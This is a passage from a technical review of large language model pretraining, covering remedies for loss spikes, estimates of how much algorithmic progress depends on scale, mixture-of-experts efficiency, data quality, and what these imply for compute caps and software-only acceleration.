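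The other remedy, clamping, limits the activations directly. The feed-forward blocks in V4 use SwiGLU, which computes two transformed copies of a vector, turns one into a gate, and multiplies the two element by element. If both copies grow tenfold, the product grows a hundredfold. DeepSeek limited the ordinary copy to between −10 and 10 and the gate to at most 10, so no product can exceed 100 in size. Kimi K3 has the same limit.

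DeepSeek reports that both remedies helped keep training stable without hurting the model, though it calls the mechanism an open question. The evidence comes from a full-scale run, but DeepSeek gives no comparison with a run that lacked either remedy, because repeating a run of V4-Pro's size would have cost too much.

### How stable production runs have become

*K2-V2* (2025) describes a dense 70-billion-parameter model from the team that later built K2-Horizon. It trained for 1.25 million steps on about 12 trillion tokens, and its software detected and reversed bad spikes automatically. The detector looks at the loss over a recent window of steps and restarts the run only if both of these conditions hold:

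- **Persistence.** The lowest loss in the window is above a floor.
- **Severity.** The highest loss in the window is above a higher threshold.

Suppose the window is 20 steps, the floor is 2.5 and the higher threshold is 4. The software goes back to the last saved checkpoint if the loss stays above 2.5 for all 20 steps and rises above 4 at some point. A loss that jumps to 9 for three steps and returns to 2 does not trigger a restart, because its lowest value is below the floor. A loss that hovers between 2.6 and 3.5 does not trigger one either, because it never reaches the higher threshold. A more sensitive version with a shorter window only alerts the engineers. Like the Ling team, the K2-V2 team tolerated narrow spikes and worried only about wide ones.

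The last checkpoint may itself be damaged if the software saved it before the window filled.

To count spikes afterwards, the team used a separate measure that compares each loss with its recent history:

score = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × typical deviation from the median)

A score above 5 counts as a spike. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. If the median is 2.00 and the typical deviation is 0.01, a loss of 2.10 scores 6.7 and is a spike. The window covers about 1% of the run, so the measure adjusts as the loss falls. The count includes spikes that a restart later erased.

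The vast majority of K2-V2's spikes came in the first 40% of pretraining, especially the first 20%. The learning rate followed a cosine curve, which would have lowered it to about two-thirds of its peak by the 40% mark, so most spikes happened while the rate was high. Small experiments had also shown that a poor combination of learning rate, weight decay and run length made spikes more frequent, and the team took this into account when choosing the weight decay.

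The flagship model of *K2-Horizon* had a different pattern. Its worst reported trouble came around step 200,000 of one of its two pretraining phases, which lasted 210,000 and 240,000 steps, so at least 44% of pretraining was already over. The team held this model's learning rate at its peak in both phases, which may be why spikes did not die out as they had in K2-V2. But the model's mixture-of-experts design and its size, 375 billion parameters, are also possible reasons.

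The flagship also lacked Grouped RMSNorm, the team's own remedy for outliers. Splitting a vector of length d into k groups lowers the largest possible normalized element from √d to √(d/k):

| Model | Vector length | Groups | Largest possible element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 1,536 | 1 | 39 |
| 3.7B | 2,560 | 2 | 36 |
| 7B | 4,096 | 4 | 32 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 4 | 36 |
| 36B (MoE) | 2,560 | 2 | 36 |
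| 375B (MoE) | 6,144 | 1 | 78 |

The flagship therefore allowed elements about twice as large as the other five models did. Its many rollbacks fit the team's view of outliers, but it differs from the other models in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

Recovery has improved more clearly than prevention, since software now reverses divergences that engineers handled by hand in OPT-175B's run.

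### Whether the explanations compete

| Explanation | Models tested | Where it starts | When it appeared | Cure | Cost of the cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding error | 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters, dense | Output layer | Late in long runs | FP32 or gradient descent with momentum in the output layer | High for FP32, almost none for momentum |
| Curvature | 640 million to 3 billion, dense | Whole network, more with depth | Learning-rate warmup | Unfreezing half the layers later | Almost none |
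| Loss of rank | 5 million to 3 billion, dense and MoE | Attention matrices | Steps 2,000 to 50,000 | Equalizing singular values every 100 steps | 4.6–6.7% in the three larger models |
| Expert outliers | 284 billion and 1.6 trillion, MoE | Mixture-of-experts layers | Repeatedly | Routing with older parameters, clamping | About 20% while routing is switched on |

Rounding error in the output layer seems to be a separate cause of loss spikes. Chen and colleagues used QK-norm in every run to rule out problems with the attention logits, and their models were dense, so no experts could produce outliers. Their time bombs also appeared late in training, whereas the curvature surges came during warmup.

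Curvature and loss of rank may be two measurements of the same failure. Ramasinghe and colleagues derive an upper bound on curvature from the product of the layers' Jacobians, and Ren and colleagues derive a lower bound on the size of the same product. The two groups also trained nearly identical billion-parameter models, with 16 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and 2,000 warmup steps. Ren's dense model collapsed around step 2,000, as its learning rate peaked, which is when a collapse would be expected if curvature were the cause. Neither group measured the other's quantity, so nobody has shown whether stable rank falls before or after curvature rises.

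Rounding could also be involved in the outliers in V4. DeepSeek trains in FP8, where one extreme value leaves less precision for the values that share its scaling factor. Clamping would then help by preserving the precision of those other values as well as by limiting the outlier itself. DeepSeek does not test this, and testing it would require a run with the experts in a higher-precision format.

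Google's PaLM team replayed the batches that came before a spike, starting from different checkpoints, and the spikes did not recur. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness lies in the parameters and the optimizer's state, and that a particular text at most triggers a spike. All four fixes are consistent with this view, since they change the model or the optimizer, not the data.

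### What small models can show about large ones

Small models let researchers reproduce a failure, change one thing and test again. The main doubt is whether the results apply to large training runs. The same doubt applies to Wortsman and colleagues' small models, which failed only at unusually high learning rates. Chen and colleagues used rates of up to 0.1 to compare number formats, more than 600 times K2-V2's peak of 0.00015, in a model with 1/2,500 as many parameters. They acknowledge that spikes in larger models under normal settings may behave differently.

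They trained on about 570 tokens per parameter, 28 times the usual compute-optimal amount, but some production models have trained on a similar amount or more. K2-V2 used 175 tokens per parameter, the K2-Horizon flagship used about 640 per active parameter, and the 3.7-billion-parameter model used about 5,800. If the drift of the logits depends mainly on how long Adam runs, these production models had ample time for it.

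Ren and colleagues can better defend their learning rates. Their smallest model has vectors of 48 numbers, and under muP a rate raised 16-fold at that width corresponds to an ordinary rate of 0.0006 in a model of about 100 million parameters. Their billion-parameter models used 0.001, close to the 0.0008 of the smallest K2-Horizon model. But they used batches of 66,000 tokens, compared with 8.4 million for K2-Horizon, so their gradients were much noisier.

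A small experiment can show that a mechanism is enough to make a training run fail, and which change prevents it, but not how often that mechanism causes failures in runs a thousand times larger. Some of the missing measurements no longer require a new training run, because the K2-Horizon team released 68 checkpoints of its flagship model along with the training logs. Anyone with enough memory to load the checkpoints can calculate the stable rank of the attention matrices, or the drift of the average output row, and check whether either changed before the loss spiked.

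## How much of algorithmic progress depends on scale, 2024–2026

Methods that prevent loss spikes rarely show up in estimates of algorithmic progress, which measure how much less compute newer methods need to reach the same loss. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) derived a 22,000-fold gain in roughly a decade from published test results, and most of the debate starts from that figure. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of that gain came from new methods, how much from better training data, and how much appeared only because training runs grew.

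### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues did not run old and new methods against each other. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, and fitted a formula to them:

loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff and D_eff are a model's parameter and training token counts, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date, so a model from 2020 counts as if it had more parameters and more data than a model of the same size from 2018. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives about a 22,000-fold reduction in compute, although later work usually quotes the figure for 2012–2023. Compute budgets grew about a million-fold over the same years.

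The figure is an extrapolation, and no comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this biases the result, because models trained with more compute may also have had better methods. A contributor to the 2024 estimate wrote in a newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

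The data also could not show whether the gain depended on scale. A version of the formula that let the exponents α and β change over time predicted held-out models almost as well as the version Ho and colleagues chose. They warned that some innovations might bring little benefit in small runs, and that their method could not separate better algorithms from better data.

### Removing one improvement at a time

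Gundlach and colleagues tested individual methods by ablation. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how many more FLOPs the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That is a poor loss, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about one in 200.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
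| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding, which marks where each token stands in the text | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU in the feed-forward blocks | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Multiplying all the individual gains together, including the step from LSTM to Transformer, implies that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM. The measured gain was 7.9 times. For four changes made since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 times and the measured gain was 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in a Model T, so the swap exaggerates how much engines have improved.

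How much the gains overlap depends on how they are measured. The figures of 7.9 and 1.33 come from lines fitted across models of many sizes. Individual training curves give 5.9 and 2.7, so the four newer changes overlap much less by that measure.

Including estimates from other papers for mixture of experts (2-fold), better data (3-fold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold) brings the small-scale total to about 76-fold, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

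### Curves with different slopes

To look for the missing gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted each family's results to

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can beat on this text.

| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
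| Transformer with four parts in the 2017 style | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the changes since 2017 gave about the same gain at every size tested. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. By these fits, this ratio more than doubles with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute, and would be about 77 at 2017 compute budgets.

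Ho and colleagues had estimated the Transformer's gain at only 7.2-fold at 10^25 FLOPs, up from 6.6-fold at 10^22. Their formula gave every architecture the same exponents, which limited how much the estimated gain could grow with scale.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most additional compute into bigger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and training tokens should grow about equally, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling after their model. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the older rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The newer rule gives 5.8 billion parameters and about 370 billion tokens, and is 3.7 times as efficient. By the same formulas, it is only about 1.2 times as efficient at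 10^20 FLOPs.

At the 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the total looks like this:

| Source of gain since the LSTM | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers sized by the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| Changing to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Gains that do not depend on scale, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The gap to 22,000 is about 6.5-fold, which Gundlach and colleagues think could come from data, tokenizers, many small innovations, or errors in their exponents. They calculated the Chinchilla gain from formulas, not experiments, and they do not know which developers followed the 2020 rule.

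An earlier version of the paper estimated a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025. That figure isn't directly comparable with the current one because its period ends two years later, when budgets were larger. But even at 2025 budgets, the current fits would give a gain of less than 10,000-fold, which is less than half the earlier estimate.

If gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. For example, the efficiency of a series of mixture-of-experts models that use more compute each year appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It does not grow relative to dense Transformers if the gain over them is a constant 2, the figure from Gundlach and colleagues.

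### Extrapolating across five orders of magnitude

The largest LSTM runs used around 10^17 FLOPs, and the 2023 budget is about 100,000 times that. Epoch AI, commenting on the earlier version, agreed that scale-dependence was probably important but called the extrapolation heroic. The slopes might change at a larger scale.

Small errors in the slopes matter a lot over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25%, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total in every case they tried, so that conclusion is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

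The exponents could be wrong in either direction. Researchers have spent years tuning large Transformers and almost no time tuning large LSTMs, so better settings might steepen the LSTM's curve. All the models processed texts of only 128 tokens, though, and Transformers may have a larger advantage on longer ones.

By these fits, an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOPs to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22. It would also have to process each text one token at a time, however many chips it ran on. Most of the 3,360-fold gain is therefore measured against a training run that would probably never have been practical.

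### Compute-dependent and compute-independent methods

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had proposed a similar division a few months earlier in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), calling scale-dependent methods compute-dependent and the others compute-independent. Their compute-dependent group included the Transformer, with an estimated gain of 20- to 50-fold, and mixture of experts, at about 7-fold.

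These estimates are rough and come from published results. The 50-fold figure compares one Transformer with an ensemble of older networks, using compute estimated from chip time. The 7-fold figure is the Switch Transformer's speedup over T5-Base, a small dense model. Its speedup over T5-Large, a fairer comparison, is 2.5-fold.

In experiments that Sanderson and colleagues also ran on small GPT-style models, three compute-independent changes (layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention) together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold. FlashAttention contributed by saving time rather than FLOPs.

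Critics objected that the experiments tested only one compute-dependent method, multi-query attention. It did not improve the loss in small models, but its purpose is to shrink the key-value cache used in text generation, and the experiments did not measure text generation. The results therefore confirm that some methods help at small scale, but provide almost no evidence on whether others need large scale.

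Critics also pointed out that a gain can grow with scale and still be predictable from small runs. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments support this, because three days of work on eight older GPUs was enough to detect the difference in slope between LSTMs and Transformers. Small runs would not predict the gain from a method whose advantage appears only above a certain size, or from one that makes small models worse.

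### How much mixture of experts saves

Mixture of experts is the best case for testing these ideas after 2020, because developers have adopted it widely and several groups have measured its gain over dense models. The estimates differ by a factor of 20 or more:

| Gain over a dense model | Compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks as models grow, reaching 1 at 937 billion parameters used per token | Fixed at 130 billion training tokens | 168 models (2022) |
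| More than 20-fold, rising above 40-fold | 10^20 FLOPs, rising to 10^25 | Over 100 small models, extrapolated (2024) |
| More than 7-fold | 10^22 FLOPs | Over 300 models and one larger test (2025) |
| 2-fold | Any | Comparisons in earlier papers (2025–2026) |

The 2022 result was discouraging. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained models with up to 512 experts per layer and found that adding experts always helped, but helped larger models less. Leaving out a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, their best routing method followed

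log loss = −0.082 log N − 0.108 log E + 0.009 log N × log E + constant

N is the number of parameters each token uses, and E is the number of experts. The last term before the constant makes the benefit of adding experts fade as N grows. Doubling the experts lowers the loss by about 3% when N is 10 million and about 2% when N is 1 billion, and the benefit vanishes near 1 trillion. For two other routing methods, it vanishes at about 85 billion.

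Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. They warned that the cutoff depended heavily on this choice and would probably rise with more training. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists the variables in each published scaling law for these models and shows that the 2022 law has no term for the amount of data.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, let the amount of data vary and allowed experts to be smaller than an ordinary feed-forward block. Their formula for the loss is

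loss = 0.47 + (2.1 / G^0.58 + 18.1) / N^0.115 + 30.8 / D^0.147

N is the total number of stored parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and G, the granularity, is how many times narrower each expert is than an ordinary feed-forward block. Each token uses G experts, so raising G does not change the amount of arithmetic in the experts.

For dense models, the fitted loss is 0.47 + 16.3 / N^0.126 + 26.7 / D^0.127, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. One of the optimal mixture-of-experts designs has 64 billion parameters in total, of which one billion are active. Its predicted loss is 2.49 after training on 29 billion tokens, which takes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOPs. By the dense formula, a dense model needs about 3.8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens and 19 times as many FLOPs to reach the same loss.

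Krajewski and colleagues attributed the 2022 result to the fixed training length. They argued that as models grow, both mixture-of-experts and dense models become badly undertrained, and then dense models win. But their own fit does not show this reversal. At 130 billion tokens, its data term is 0.72 for mixture of experts and 1.04 for dense models, so mixture of experts stays ahead at any model size.

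Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), from Ant Group's Ling project, offer more direct evidence in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They first worked out the best settings for each kind of model. For the same compute, mixture-of-experts models did best with fewer FLOPs per token and more tokens than dense models. By their fitted rules, a run of 10^22 FLOPs should use about 320 billion tokens with mixture of experts and 180 billion with a dense model. Training both on the same amount of text therefore puts mixture of experts at a disadvantage.

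They then predicted that a well-chosen design would have a gain above 7 at 10^22 FLOPs, and tested this prediction with Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion of them for each token. They trained it on a trillion tokens alongside a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, which needed about seven times as much compute. The dense model learned faster early on, but by the end the losses were within about 0.01 of each other. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 across a large set of benchmarks and the dense model averaged 44.0. Individual scores varied widely, and on the reasoning test BBH the dense model scored 48.0 to Ling-mini-beta's 35.7.

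Tian and colleagues give three reasons why their gain is smaller than the one Krajewski and colleagues reported in 2024. The earlier study used the same training settings throughout, started from a sparser design, and defined granularity differently. Its largest runs also appear to have used less than 10^20 FLOPs, so the figure for 10^25 FLOPs is an extrapolation of more than five orders of magnitude, as far as in the LSTM comparison.

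Both groups found that the gain grows slowly with compute, which contradicts the constant 2-fold gain in Gundlach and colleagues' total. In the 2024 study, the gain doubles when compute grows about 100,000-fold, whereas the Transformer's gain over the LSTM more than doubles with every tenfold increase. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) raises the possibility that adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and not the exponents, in which case the gain would hardly depend on scale. The groups disagree more about the size of the gain than about how fast it grows.

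Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 12,000. That would not explain the historical trend, because most large models were still dense in 2023, but it matters more for progress since then.

All these estimates count FLOPs and leave out memory and communication. If a dense run reaches 40% utilization and a mixture-of-experts run reaches 21%, as Beam did, a 7-fold saving in FLOPs becomes a 3.7-fold saving in chip time. Krajewski and colleagues found a related problem in one of their models, which trained more slowly in practice with 16-fold granularity than with 8-fold because routing took too long.

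### Data quality as the larger cause

Other researchers think most of the gain came from better training text. Epoch AI considers the researcher Beren Millidge's case for this view the strongest. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now filter and rebalance their text heavily, and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend a lot on data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

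Training on a stronger model's outputs can save much compute. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities and used about 3% of its training compute. Such figures overstate the saving because they leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

Epoch AI notes that the basic model design has changed little. Its best guess is that software progress, including data and post-training, reduces the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with a range of 2- to 50-fold. At tenfold a year, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would bring a million-fold gain, which is hard to attribute to differences between two Transformers. Models have also improved recently without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Epoch AI does not attribute all the progress to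 data, because some estimates that exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

Comparing models trained with similar compute helps separate the causes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, does far better than GPT-3 on the knowledge test MMLU, although both used about the same training compute. From this comparison, Epoch AI estimates a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year, or about 30- to 3,000-fold over five years.

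The two large scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, explain little of that gain. GPT-3 was already a Transformer. It had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, a better balance of parameters and tokens would have reduced its compute by about two-thirds, a 3-fold gain. The rest must come from other sources, such as mixture of experts, better data and post-training. The comparison does not separate these, and developers can choose training data that raises MMLU scores in particular.

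Estimates of the gain from data alone also vary. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a gain of at most 3-fold, because most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in a large comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPs. Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain with newer datasets at about 10^19 FLOPs. The difference in scale may explain part of the disagreement. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited by Forethought, claims that filtering helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is better not to filter at all. If so, the 12-fold gain would shrink in a large run, while gains from mixture of experts would grow.

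### What small experiments leave out

None of these measurements can show the value of a method that mainly keeps large runs from failing. One example is QK-norm, which Marin's engineers had to add partway through their run. A 3.6-million-parameter model at an ordinary learning rate would finish training with or without QK-norm, and an ablation would probably put the method's gain close to 1×.

Gundlach and colleagues trained the LSTMs and both kinds of Transformer with gradient clipping and learning-rate warmup, so the progress they measured does not include any gains from these stabilizing methods.

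Extending the fitted line to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs also assumes that the 2017-style Transformer in the experiments, which uses post-norm, would train successfully at that size. The GLM-130B team, working at more than 10^23 FLOPs, could not train an ordinary post-norm model stably. If the older model could not finish training, the modern design's measured 1.33-fold advantage would mean little.

Methods that only make better use of chips show no gain when compared at equal FLOPs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For nine of them, the original experiments used almost no training compute. Many of the nine carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, so their developers did not need to train a model to the end. Testing ZeRO took hardware about as fast as 50 Nvidia H100 GPUs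 combined, but a negligible number of FLOPs.

No one knows how much these methods have contributed overall. To measure it, researchers would have to attempt large runs with the old methods and record how many fail, and few developers would pay for that.

### Caps on training compute

How much algorithmic progress depends on scale matters for proposals to limit the compute used in a training run. Algorithmic progress weakens such a cap, because developers can do more each year within the same limit. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10^24 FLOPs. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold a year, so it would also restrict algorithmic research.

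If most efficiency gains come only with larger runs, the historical rate overstates the progress to expect if run size is capped. Using the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought calculates that if runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOPs, efficiency would have improved only 155-fold from 2017 to 2025, rather than 21,400-fold. It would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7.

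After five years of 3-fold annual progress, a 10^24 FLOP training run would match one that takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOPs today. If efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, it would match a run of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOPs. Even the slower rate may be an overestimate, because almost all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, which can happen only once. Slower progress would let a cap hold for longer and reduce the need to restrict research. But nobody has measured the rate at 10^24 FLOPs, and a cap would do less to slow progress that comes from better data.

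The conclusion reverses for a policy that lets runs grow while trying to hold back new algorithms. Forethought's example is the proposal *AI 2040*, in which runs grow from 10^26 FLOPs to 10^32 by 2035 while algorithmic progress slows. Scale-dependent methods become easier to notice as runs grow. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it.

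Barnett found that many algorithmic innovations needed little compute to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs on eight GPUs. About half of the 36 innovations studied could have been developed under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or with a cluster no faster than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips probably won't either. Sanderson and colleagues also expect hardware controls to slow progress but not stop it.

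This is consistent with Forethought's argument, because discovering a method and benefiting from it can take very different amounts of compute. A laboratory limited to small runs could have invented the Transformer, but at 10^17 FLOPs the gain would have been tens of times rather than hundreds.

Barnett counted only the successful experiments in the paper that introduced each method, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. The compute used to develop new methods is also rising. It grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOPs in 2028, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level, 10 to 100 times below what developers used for frontier models in 2025, could then slow research as well as training.

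### Software-only acceleration

Some researchers expect that AI systems able to do AI research will set off a feedback loop, in which better systems find better algorithms, which produce still better systems, without any more chips. Progress would accelerate if each doubling of all the research done so far more than doubled efficiency, and slow down if it less than doubled efficiency. Published estimates disagree about which is the case.

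According to Epoch AI, those estimates contain two errors that push in opposite directions. They assume software progress of 3-fold a year, and a faster rate would mean that research has been more productive. They also credit research with gains that came from larger training runs, which would not continue if the number of chips stayed fixed. The post concludes that runaway acceleration is less likely than its author had thought, though still possible. AI systems could get around the limit by improving training data or reinforcement learning environments, since that work may depend less on the size of the run.

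Forethought also finds that scale-dependence could imply either slower or faster future progress at fixed compute. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than it looked, which suggests that future progress at fixed compute would be slow too. But if each level of compute makes new methods worthwhile, past progress is a poorer guide to the future. An AI research effort that began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOPs might find many methods that bring no benefit at 10^27. How far such an effort gets could then depend on the size of training runs when it starts, as well as on how many chips it has.
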